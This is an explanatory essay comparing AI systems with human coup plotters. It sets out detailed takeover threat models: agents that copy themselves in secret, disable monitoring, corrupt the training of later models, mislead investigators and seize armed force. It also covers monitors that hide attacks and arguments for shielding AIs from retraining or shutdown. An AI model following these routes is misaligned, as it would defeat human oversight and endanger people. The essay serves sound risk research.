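# How AI systems differ from human plotters in a seizure of power

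## What human plotters depend on and how AI systems differ

A seizure of power is an attempt by a group to take control of a state or society against its rules and the will of those in charge. The most familiar kind is the coup d'état, in which a small number of officers or officials turn part of the state against its own government. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and found that about half failed. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether AI systems might one day try to take power too, to pursue goals that nobody meant them to have. Would such an attempt fail, as many coups do, or are AI systems too unlike human plotters for the comparison to hold?

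A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the calculations AI models need. Each running instance of the model is called a copy. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, each with its own task and its own record of what it has read and done. An attempt by "an AI" to take power would therefore probably involve many copies, perhaps of more than one model. When writers on the subject say that such systems "want" things or have "goals", they mean that the systems choose actions that tend to bring about some outcome, whether or not anything inside them resembles human wanting.

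### What a coup needs

Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968) defines a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to remove the government's control of the rest. Plotters start without an army or a mass movement, so they must get the force they need from the state itself. Within the armed forces, they must win over a few units that will act and keep all the others from acting for the short time that the coup takes.

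A single formation that stays loyal to the government may be enough to defeat a coup, because modern soldiers have fast transport and good communications. Morocco's defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir, owned a heavily annotated copy of the handbook when his coup failed in August 1972. Air force jets, reportedly on his orders, fired on the king's airliner but failed to bring it down. Loyal troops came to protect the king, others went on to the rebels' air base, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. Rulers know that their survival can depend on a few units. During the war of June 1967, the head of Syria's junta kept the country's two best brigades in barracks, away from the front, because his government depended on them. He had used those same brigades to take power the year before, when his predecessor's brigades were out of the capital or already infiltrated.

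Each additional military unit means more people to approach, and each approach risks exposing the plot. Plotters have to agree beforehand on who will do what and who will get which post afterward. Luttwak argues that no sudden coup can happen without such talks, and that a regime's agents can overhear them or sit in on them. Agents sometimes start a plot of their own to see who joins. More generally, any member of a plot or witness to it might inform those in charge, even if none of them is a spy. For example, a battalion that normally takes its orders directly from headquarters will probably query or report an order from a brigade commander whom the plotters have won over.

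The regime also has trouble trusting its spies, who are well placed to join the plot and share in its rewards. Rulers who fear coups therefore run several spy services that do not talk to one another, so that an agent tempted to switch sides has to consider that another agent may be among the plotters. They split up their armed forces for a similar reason. South Korea did the opposite in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations into one command for efficiency. Two years later, the general who led that command used it to seize power.

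Singh uses game theory to explain why officers who had no part in a plot so often do not stop it. In a coordination game, each player does best by making the same choice as the others, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Officers are in that position during a coup. They do not want to end up on the losing side or fight a civil war with their own colleagues, so they back whichever side they expect to win.

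Fear of punishment can decide whether an officer joins a coup. Suppose an officer has no opinion on who ought to rule and puts the coup's chance of success at *p*. The penalty for backing a coup that fails is *F* (prison or a firing squad), and the penalty for standing by a government that falls is *G* (perhaps the loss of a career). The expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*F* for joining and *pG* for staying loyal, so joining is safer only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *G*). If the two penalties are equal, the officer joins once success looks more likely than failure. If *F* is nine times *G*, the officer needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of success. The chance of success itself depends on how many other officers join, so the same army can settle into general loyalty or general revolt, and a change in expectations can tip it from one to the other.

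Plotters can therefore use information as a weapon, as Singh explained in an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* shortly after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016. They take over the main broadcasters, shut down the ones they do not need and announce that they have already won. Commanders who believe the announcement fall into line and so make it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. A broadcast works better than private messages because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too. The Turkish plotters failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan appeared on it. They also had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face is more convincing, because he would be unlikely to do so unless he expected to succeed.

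The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the coordination theory in outline but thinks it leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and the other from the Soviet Union, and Singh concluded that ideology and civilians hardly matter. Orbach points to the plot against Hitler in July 1944. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the plot collapsed once word spread that he had survived, whatever the plotters told their colleagues about support in the army. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. These cases show that officers' guesses about one another depend on things the plotters cannot change quickly, such as what soldiers believe and whom they revere,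 but they do not overturn the theory.

Plotters also have to keep power once they have taken it. Luttwak thinks that they could carry out a coup in Britain but would probably lose power again soon, because officials and the public would act to restore a legitimate government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going, and that people in any of these roles can refuse. Someone without an army can't easily raise one in secret either, because that takes many people and a long time. The report, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is mainly concerned with a human leader who replaces all these people with obedient AI systems. That differs from AI systems acting on goals of their own,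 but both cases can be compared with human plotters, who have needed the cooperation of many others to take and hold power.

### Where the comparison matters

Within the literature on AI risk, the question has a definite place. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out the case for concern in six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070, he proposes:

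1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and will be able to afford it.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage.
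5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

The history of coups is relevant to whether great harm becomes permanent loss. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system is seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Correction can be easy, as when a laboratory sees a system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith does not assume that correction will succeed or that it will fail. He can imagine AI systems stealing money, taking over infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale before people stop them and governments and companies tighten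 their rules.

The two outcomes in dispute are containment, in which people stop an attempt while they can still undo it, and snowballing, in which each gain makes the next one easier until people can no longer stop the attempt. Some attempts might end in neither. Carlsmith considers a system with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only by an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet. People might then end up sharing power with it, though he thinks things would already be dire by that point and doubts the arrangement would last.

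Early failures could help people prepare. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, for instance by breaking out of closed test environments. He calls such events "warning shots", and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the description. He also warns against relying on warning shots, because more capable systems are better at judging which attempts people would detect. The warnings may therefore grow rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. Governments face the same problem with human plotters who wait for the right moment, since a year without signs of a plot does not prove that officers are loyal.

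The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people necessarily losing theirs. He separates three kinds of loss: AI systems might actively exercise illegitimate control over people, leave people unable to build decent lives for themselves, or take away humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. Most coups do none of this to humanity as a whole, since they hand the state from some humans to others. Like human plotters, however, AI systems would need to coordinate, and Bales notes that whether they could seize power at all depends on whether they could do this. That in turn depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation needs, whether people have something better to offer them, and whether they have better means of making agreements with one another than with people.

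### Six differences

Human conspirators gain members slowly, by persuading them. A new copy of a model needs only the weights and hardware to run on, and it starts with everything the model learned in training. It may also work much faster than a person. Forethought expects AI systems well beyond those of early 2025 to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. One reason for such expectations is the speed of hardware. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times. That ratio, about ten million to one, is a poor guide to how much faster a model reasons, because a model performs a huge number of calculations for every word it produces.

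Copies that run from the same weights also start with the same dispositions, which no two officers do. Goal uniformity is the degree to which copies aim for the same outcome in the world. Identical weights do not guarantee it, because copies can have self-referring goals, which are goals about the holder's own fate or score. Two politicians who each think "I should be president" are rivals because they share that thought. Copies that each aim for the highest score in a contest would also be rivals.

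An officer who joins a failed coup may be executed. But when an operator shuts down one copy of an AI system, only that copy stops. The weights remain, and other copies may carry on with the same work, so a system that cared only about some result in the world might have little reason to mind. In the calculation above, *F* would be smaller, and a copy would need less confidence before joining. *F* need not fall to zero, because a failed attempt might lead developers to retrain the model or delete its weights, and a system with a goal to protect would lose something in either case.

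A government cannot learn a general's loyalties by examining his brain, but AI developers have a model's weights and can record its internal calculations as it runs. Interpretability research tries to work out from this data what the model represents or computes. Developers can also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and can repeat the same test on it thousands of times. How much they learn depends on how good their methods are and on whether the model can tell it is being tested.

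Copies of an AI system also depend on equipment. A fugitive officer can hide in a farmhouse with little more than food, but a copy runs only where it has suitable chips, electricity and cooling, and it needs network links to reach anything else. People build and maintain nearly all of this equipment. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, as Carlsmith observes, and the world's infrastructure mostly suits human users. More automation would make the copies less dependent on people.

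The table pairs each difference with the human limit it changes. It lists possibilities without estimating how likely each one is.

| Difference | Human limit it changes | How it could help an attempt grow | How it could help people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can be copied | Plotters find and persuade recruits one at a time | New members need no persuading, and lost ones are easy to replace | More copies use more computing power and leave more traces; a flaw found in one copy is probably present in all |
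| They act fast | Planning and agreement take people days or weeks | The attempt may be far along before officials have met | Automated monitors are fast too, and steps that need people or factories still take their usual time |
| Copies may share goals | Members want different things, and any of them may inform | Copies have less to bargain over and less reason to betray one another | If one copy would refuse or inform, the others probably would as well; self-referring goals turn copies into rivals |
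| They need not fear death | Prison and execution deter people | Copies may take risks that few people would accept | Copies may put up no fight against shutdown, or may act too early and give the attempt away |
| Their weights can be inspected | Officials have to infer loyalty from behaviour and from spies | Systems that help with inspection could learn what inspectors look for, and clean results could create false confidence | Developers can look for dangerous aims before anything happens, and can repeat tests at will |
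| They run on hardware and power that people supply | People can scatter, hide and live for long periods without the state | Computers with many owners in many countries offer many places to run, and owners may hesitate to switch off services they need | Operators can cut off electricity, network links or access to accelerators |

Much of this list is older than today's AI models. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes what a mind might gain by running on a computer, whether it is an artificial intelligence or an "upload", meaning a human mind transferred to software. One advantage is speed. A mind that ran just 10 per cent faster than a person would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. Another is copying. A human child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a digital mind can copy itself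 as quickly as it finds hardware. Sotala estimated that if home computers became a hundred times more powerful, a single mind that hijacked them as successfully as the best malware authors of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself.

Sotala includes both shared goals and the acceptance of deletion under "perfect co-operation". Large groups of self-interested people often fail to get things they all want, because each member can leave the work to the others. Copies with one goal and no self-interest would not have this problem. Drawing on Carl Shulman's 2010 theory of "superorganisms", Sotala adds that a copy might accept its own deletion as long as other copies survived. He cautions that uploads might cooperate no better than people do, in which case a population explosion could leave them worse off.

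Sotala's list of advantages omits two of the six differences, inspection by human overseers and dependence on hardware and power that people run. He does discuss how easy digital minds might be to understand, but he counts this as an advantage for the mind, which could use the knowledge to improve itself. He treats hardware as a limit on how many copies can exist, which a digital mind could raise by buying computers or breaking into them. A list of advantages would naturally leave out inspection and dependence, but they give people two of the main ways in which they might stop an attempt. Nine years later Carlsmith listed computing power, automated infrastructure and human labour among the things that a system seeking power would have to obtain, possibly while people were trying to stop it.

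## The case that the differences help AI systems snowball

Luttwak's plotters run a risk with every officer they approach, because any officer may inform on them. The case for snowballing begins with a group that never has to approach anyone. Shulman (2010) described such a group in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, long before today's AI models. A whole brain emulation, or upload, would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Like any software, it could be saved, copied and deleted. Shulman calls a set of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

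### Copies that accept deletion

Every copy started from the same saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties. Before relying on the copies, an operator could test them exhaustively, put them in staged situations and examine their software as it ran. If the copies kept running, their values would diverge, because different experiences can change what a person values. Under Shulman's remedy, each copy runs for a limited time, then consents to deletion and is replaced by a fresh copy from the same file. A group of any size could keep the same motives this way, and its members could work together without laws or contracts to enforce their promises.

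Shulman thinks some copies of human beings would consent to being deleted and replaced by the previous night's copy. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion and replacement as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might fear deletion but put a cause above their own survival, as some soldiers do.

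Competition would then multiply the emulations willing to be deleted. An employer could save a worker at peak alertness and start a fresh copy for each short job, which Shulman thinks might raise output severalfold. As emulations became plentiful, wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware they run on. Emulations that refused deletion would produce less and could no longer pay for their own computing. So superorganisms could come to dominate even if few emulations were suited to them at the start.

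To show how this affects deterrence, Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who each care about their own survival. Either could wipe out the other in a first strike, but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For a self-concerned individual, attacking therefore means a 90 per cent chance of death. If death is worth 0 and an ordinary life in peace is worth 1, the attack is worth the risk only if life after victory is worth more than 10, so nearly everyone would refuse.

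By contrast, if a superorganism attacks with 100 million copies and wins with only 10 million left, the survivors can use the spoils of war to build new hardware and start more copies from the same files. Returning to its old size would take about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks at one doubling every three weeks, a pace Shulman considers possible for an economy of emulations. The group would then have no rival left. Shulman argues that its members would regard the loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day. The example assumes that enough factories, power stations and saved files survive the retaliation. An enemy who could destroy those would still be threatening something the superorganism values.

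A superorganism would also find it easier to hold power, because it would not depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. It could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of copies of a few tested files, enough to assign one to every other resident. Shulman thought such a force might enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or keep a totalitarian state in place forever.

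Superorganisms that distrusted one another could also police a treaty with mixed teams of inspectors. The teams would send only short public messages and regularly return to their saved states, so that no inspector carried secrets home. If many superorganisms joined the treaty, they could form a single world authority without one lineage having to defeat all the others.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulation economies Shulman draws on, has disputed the argument, and Shulman called it a very brief sketch. Part of it carries over easily to AI models. Many copies of a model stop when their task is over, so the frequent restarts that Shulman recommends are already ordinary practice. But his emulations come from people whose characters are known, whereas a model's dispositions come from training, and its developers may not know what they are.

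### A handful of minds behind thousands of copies

Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, has asked why the checks that protect people from one another might fail against AI systems. He doubts that those checks work very well even among people. He estimates that countries in recent history have averaged more than one civil war and coup per century, driven largely by technological change, economic change and political bargaining. If AI compresses more than a century of such change into a short period, conflict would be unsurprising. People might enter it owning most of the wealth while contributing little to the economy and commanding no armed force. They would also be easy to tell apart from AI systems, making them an obvious target for a coalition.

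His first reason for thinking AI systems would be worse than human rivals is that they are far more alike. A plot that needs thousands of people has thousands of chances to fail, since each person decides independently whether to inform. But thousands of AI agents at one company may all derive from a few models that the company trained in much the same way. If one agent would join a plot, most of the others probably would too. Any remaining differences would be between a handful of models, and small groups of people often manage to strike deals.

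Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point when he interviewed Ajeya Cotra in the September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. He said that when copies of one model get similar prompts, "it's like one guy, really". Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR on the risk of losing control of AI systems, compared them to 1,200 copies of one person in 1,200 separate rooms. Anyone who saw what one of them did would learn a lot about what the others would do.

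In the coordination game that Singh described, plotters use broadcasts to steer officers' guesses about one another. An AI copy that knew it was one of many could instead use its own inclination as evidence of the others' inclinations, and might not need a broadcast. This evidence weakens as copies receive different instructions and read different things.

Finnveden thinks economics favours this sameness. Training a capable model costs a lot, so developers spread the cost by using one model for many jobs. They will want some specialists, such as a model that knows one company's code in depth, but even those would probably start from a common base, and developers would have reason to occasionally share general lessons among them. Any dangerous disposition in the base could spread along with the useful skills. AI systems also write code, train new models and handle security, so a model with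 unwanted goals would have many chances to pass them on.

Finnveden also explains how one company's AI systems might pull far ahead of everyone else's. As long as progress is exponential, a four-month lead keeps the leader ahead by a constant ratio. But he thinks that AI systems which improve their own successors would produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date in months and *T* is the date at which capability would become infinite. A developer four months behind is at 1/(*T* − *t* + 4), so the ratio of the leader's capability to that developer's is (*T* − *t* + 4)/(*T* − *t*). The leader is a third ahead twelve months before *T* and has five times the other developer's capability one month before *T*. Real growth cannot become infinite, so it would have to slow at some point,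 and the gap would be smaller if rivals could benefit from the leader's advances. Hidden AI systems might also widen the gap by sabotaging other developers.

If several companies remained equally advanced, their AI systems could still agree to share power. One group of systems might do better by informing on the others and asking people for a reward. Finnveden hopes people would reward the informers but isn't sure, especially if many systems suddenly began accusing one another.

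### When people cannot recognise a plot

Those accusations would be hard to judge. Finnveden's other main point is that once AI systems reach some level of capability, people may have no way to tell whether they are planning anything. Developers could train a model to report that a conspiracy exists or that none does, so neither report would help people who could not check the evidence.

This problem can arise without collusion. Suppose a company trains a monitoring model by rewarding it for flagging actions that human reviewers then recognise as attacks. The monitor gets no reward for flagging an attack that the reviewers would not recognise even after careful study, so if it aims only for a high score, it has no reason to flag that attack. Having two models debate before a human judge might expose the attack, but Finnveden thinks nobody yet knows whether such debates lead judges to the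 truth.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described how people could lose control of AI systems in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (August 2026). Developers increasingly let earlier AI systems build the tasks used to train later ones, so people understand less about what the training rewards. When a company catches a model cheating, it trains the model not to cheat. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide its cheating from closer and longer scrutiny. Greenblatt fears that repeated rounds of this training will teach models to hide their cheating, particularly in work that is hard for people to check.

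Patel replied that parents also punish their children, who do not usually grow up to conspire against them. He added that audits by the AI company Anthropic had found less misbehaviour over several generations of models, even as training that rewards results took up more of the computing. Greenblatt answered that evolution gave children social instincts, whereas a model goes through far more training and may recognise an audit as a test. He had expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, and thought this had roughly happened, apart from a recent rise in misbehaviour that surprised him. Patel asked how anyone could refute a theory in which better results might mean greater danger. Greenblatt granted that better scores were some evidence of improvement, but argued that a falling average is weak evidence about the rare cases that matter most for a seizure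 of power.

### Rivals can win too

Finnveden does not think all the AI systems would have to cooperate. He cites Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires while fighting other Spaniards. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) had earlier used both conquests to argue that a small AI force might defeat a much larger human one.

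Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors. A Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, but he beat it and took the survivors into his army. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor in an ambush. The Spanish then fought a civil war among themselves while putting down Inca rebellions, and Spain still ended up in control.

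Disease is the obvious alternative explanation. Kokotajlo accepts that it contributed, but points out that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had been in their capital, and that it killed his allies too. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque also seized ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand men and no help from plague. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, says the cases prove nothing about AI. But they do show that defenders can lose even when the attackers quarrel among themselves. Cortés and Pizarro also exploited divisions among the people they conquered, and Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems could do the same by advising one human faction against another. If so, much would depend on how united people remained.

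A seizure of power might also spread among AI systems that had never agreed on a plan. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a world where AI systems run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single system that misbehaves fails, because the others oppose it or alert people. All of them may therefore behave well as long as each expects the rest to. But if enough of them come to expect a takeover to succeed, joining becomes the better choice for the others too. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup. As in the officer's calculation, each system that joins raises *p*, the chance of success, for those still deciding.

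A war could start the process by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. One system might then try to seize control of its own score by disrupting the part of the world it runs. The disruption would make human control look weaker, which might prompt another system to do the same. This bears on the debate over goal uniformity because systems with self-referring goals could all join in, each for its own sake. They might fall out afterwards, as the Spaniards did, but people would not necessarily regain control.

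Small failures could give people warning. If an AI system wanted control of a computer for only thirty seconds, it might do something odd early on and reveal the fault. Christiano worries that developers would just train that behavior out of systems, and that the systems would learn to wait for a bigger opportunity. He gave this kind of scenario a probability in the tens of per cent, and said that if the danger was real, people would probably see clear experimental evidence first.

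### From a hidden foothold to armed force

Cotra's version starts with computers that people already run for AI systems. She helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had changed, including how many of them cooperated and how ambitious their aims were, not how likely a takeover had become.

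The path begins when agents gain an employee's level of access inside an AI company. They use it to start more agents on their own and turn off the monitoring. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment and imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents, few enough that nobody notices the computing power they use. These agents have no fixed budget or deadline, unlike agents working on a task that people set. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems would quite likely be able to do this within six months unless security improved dramatically. Her forecast covers only this first step, and she acknowledged that she could not fully judge the companies' defences.

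Meanwhile, the company keeps training new models, perhaps every few weeks. The hidden agents invite each new model to join them, or tamper with its training data so that it will be loyal to them. More capable members make the group better at hiding and at weakening the company's security. Employees hand more and more research to AI systems to move faster, so the group's work is hidden among a large amount of legitimate activity. Eventually the group controls the company's operations and the development of its later models.

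Investigators might not discover any of this. Cotra and her colleagues relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the agents' records, and she said they had no protection against that model lying to them. A hidden group could tamper with the models that investigators use. If such a model left something out, people might assume it was an accident, because AI systems make many unintentional mistakes. Patel suggested that independently developed models could monitor the leading ones. Cotra doubts that openly available models could do so, because she expects them to remain much less capable.

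In the last stage, governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models for planning, and later for drones and robots, because countries that refuse would fall behind. The hidden group could then seize hard power, meaning the physical force to compel people. People would already have put the systems in place, so the group would not need to break into barracks or recruit officers.

### What each step assumes

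| Step | Difference it relies on most | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start hidden copies inside a company | Copying | They can get the necessary access, and nobody accounts for all the accelerators |
| The copies work together and none informs | Shared goals | They want the same outcome, and go on wanting it as their experiences diverge |
| New models join | Shared goals | The group can win over or alter models with different weights, and later training does not undo the change |
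| The group survives monitoring and investigation | Human ignorance | People cannot check what their AI monitors tell them, and carry on without an answer |
| The group directs the development of later models | Human ignorance | People hand over the work before they can verify it |
| The group gains armed force | Copying and human ignorance | Armed forces rely on a few models, and keep no independent means of stopping them |

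Whatever AI agents want in the long run, they might take the first step of starting more copies of themselves simply because extra help would improve their chances at a task. With the right access, they could do this quickly, but it is doubtful whether a company would overlook the computing power the copies used.

Shulman's argument explains why copies of one model would cooperate better than it explains why a new model would join them. The copies share motives because they come from one saved file, but a new model has new weights and may not share the old one's goals. The hidden agents would have to persuade it or corrupt its training, and if they failed, it could report them, just as a human recruit could. Christiano's account partly addresses this problem, since models with different goals might join if they expected the attempt to succeed, but a small group in hiding can't show them that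 it is winning.

The case therefore depends mostly on people remaining unaware of the group through every other step. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but she does not think it obvious that they would catch it even if progress took twice as long. If people discovered the group early, they could still respond, because it would be running on a company's computers and would command no weapons. The attempt would become irreversible only if people kept handing over control of factories and armed forces while the group remained hidden.

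## The case that the differences leave AI systems easier to contain

Writers who expect people to contain an AI seizure of power give different reasons. Some think AI plotters would have the same troubles as human plotters, above all in getting many participants to act together. Others think AI plotters would be at a greater disadvantage than any human conspirator, because their makers can inspect, test, alter and deactivate them. It is possible to accept either view without the other, and they support different policies.

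### Why shared values may not be enough

Robin Hanson objected to Shulman's idea of superorganisms in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. As Hanson read him, Shulman assumed that a mind's values would fit into a small file, which any number of copies could use with almost no extra resources. Hanson thought biology and human organisations suggest otherwise. The parts of one brain serve the same ends more reliably than the members of a species do, and a team or a firm shares more values than a nation. Coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but Hanson thought it far from obvious how much coordination depends on shared values.

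Members of a group who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. Two search parties looking for a lost child may comb the same field because neither knows where the other has looked. Hanson argued that many things besides shared values affect whether a group acts together, so nobody should assume that a group with one set of values will behave like one agent.

He also expected values to drift. An engineer may not be able to separate a mind's values from the rest of what it has learned. If so, copies that adapt to different jobs may come to differ in values as well as abilities, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from the same file. Hanson replied that this would greatly reduce innovation. There may be no easy way to merge everything the specialised copies have learned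 into one mind, and the mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Evolution and culture have already fitted people for loyal teams, so choosing minds for even greater loyalty might reduce other qualities, such as mental agility.

Hanson thought most of the gains Shulman described could be had cheaply through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to start life with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay its way. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of someone else, and extending those rights to copies of the same mind would cost little more. Hanson granted that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than strangers. He expected this to produce somewhat larger organisations,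 but not one the size of a civilisation.

The point about contracts is stronger against Shulman's economic argument than against a plot, because conspirators can't use the courts to enforce their agreements. A colonel whose fellow plotters promise him a ministry can't sue them if they break the promise. Shared values would therefore be most useful in projects like a seizure of power.

Drift is a weaker obstacle for today's AI models than for emulations. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so two copies on different tasks differ only in what they have read and done, and an operator can restart either one. Drift would become a bigger obstacle if developers retrained copies for special jobs, or if later models kept learning as they worked.

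### A billion copies as many parties

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems with human-like skills could threaten civilisation through numbers alone, if they were about as numerous as humans and set out to disempower humanity. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* objects that this assumes the systems can coordinate fluidly across their whole population.

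Sceptics in online debates about AI risk make the same objection about a billion copies of some future model. They argue that asking whether "the AI" could seize power is like asking whether "the military" could overthrow the US government. A general who gave the order would need subordinates to carry it out, and they would probably report him. The copies would likewise have to organise themselves, escape notice and keep control after winning.

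There are several reasons to doubt that the copies would form one party:

- Competing companies train different models, and then adapt each of them to different uses.
- Copies of a single model may have self-referring goals, which would make them rivals.
- A copy that can predict how the others reason still has to divide up the work with them and keep its information in step with theirs. Large organisations waste a lot of effort on this.
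- The ability to coordinate will probably improve by degrees. People would then see AI systems acting in larger and larger groups, and could pull back before the groups became too powerful.

The last of these depends on people noticing and responding in time. The harms of climate change have been plain for decades, yet governments have found it hard to act on them.

Critics reply that a population of AI copies would be closer to a single agent than any nation has ever been, because software can coordinate in ways no army can. A developer can retrain a model once and send the new weights to millions of copies. AI systems are also easier to merge than people. Engineers already combine models by doing arithmetic on their weights, and they could train a new model on what several older ones have learned.

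Updating every copy of an AI system together helps whoever controls the update. While the developer controls it, a single correction reaches every copy, and the plotters would have to capture the update process before they could use it. Merging copies by combining their weights partly addresses Hanson's doubt that specialised copies could pool what they had learned. But rival AI systems would need a merger that turned two agents with conflicting goals into one agent pursuing an agreed compromise, and combining weights may not do that.

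### Whether AI systems would do better within the law

Even if AI systems could coordinate, they would try to seize power only if they preferred it to the alternatives. Fighting uses up resources and may fail. Systems that worked much better than people, and could keep what they earned, might grow rich by selling their labour. They would also have a reason to respect property, since if AI systems robbed people, they might also rob one another.

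In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) draws on this kind of reasoning to propose granting AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals in the open. Much work on AI safety aims to stop systems with unwanted goals from gaining independence, which Barnett thinks gives them a reason to deceive people. In more recent comments, he predicts that people and AI systems will coexist peacefully, though he considers human extinction a small but credible risk. Barnett co-founded the AI company Mechanize and acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI's progress, but says he formed his main views before he was in a position to do so.

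Political scientists have a model of why war is usually a worse choice than a deal, which also helps to explain why wars happen anyway. Suppose AI systems and people are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. The AI systems would win a fight with probability *p*, and the damage from fighting would be *a* for the AI systems and *h* for people. The AI systems can expect *p* − *a* from a fight, and people can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Both sides do better than fighting if the AI systems receive any share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h*. With even odds and damage of 0.1 to each side, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting.

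Simon Goldstein applies this model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and reaches a less comforting conclusion than Barnett. He thinks two well-known causes of war are especially likely between people and AI systems. One is poor information. Suppose the AI systems put their chance of winning at 0.8 while people put it at 0.3. With the same losses from fighting as before, the AI systems will demand at least 0.7 and people will offer at most 0.4, so they can't reach a deal. Goldstein expects such misjudgements partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

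The other cause is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. If *p* is 0.5 today but will be 0.9 in two years, AI systems that accept half now will have reason to demand at least 0.8 later. People who foresee this may prefer to shut the systems down at once, and systems that foresee the shutdown may prefer to strike first. A faster shift in power makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to build institutions that both sides trust.

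Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer or can defend what they own. Once AI labour is cheap enough, AI systems may want little from people except land and resources. They could also uphold property rights among themselves without respecting those of humans. Similarly, European powers divided up much of Africa by agreement among themselves and gave the people who lived there no say.

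AI systems cannot currently own property or sign contracts in their own name, so the lawful route would exist only if people granted them those rights. Doing so could also remove other protections. If a system had a right to keep its property and its present goals, its developer could no longer freely retrain it or shut it down, and the other argument for containment depends on the developer's power to do both.

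### Makers who can read, test, alter and switch off

The best-known statement of that argument is "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI and is much more pessimistic, quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

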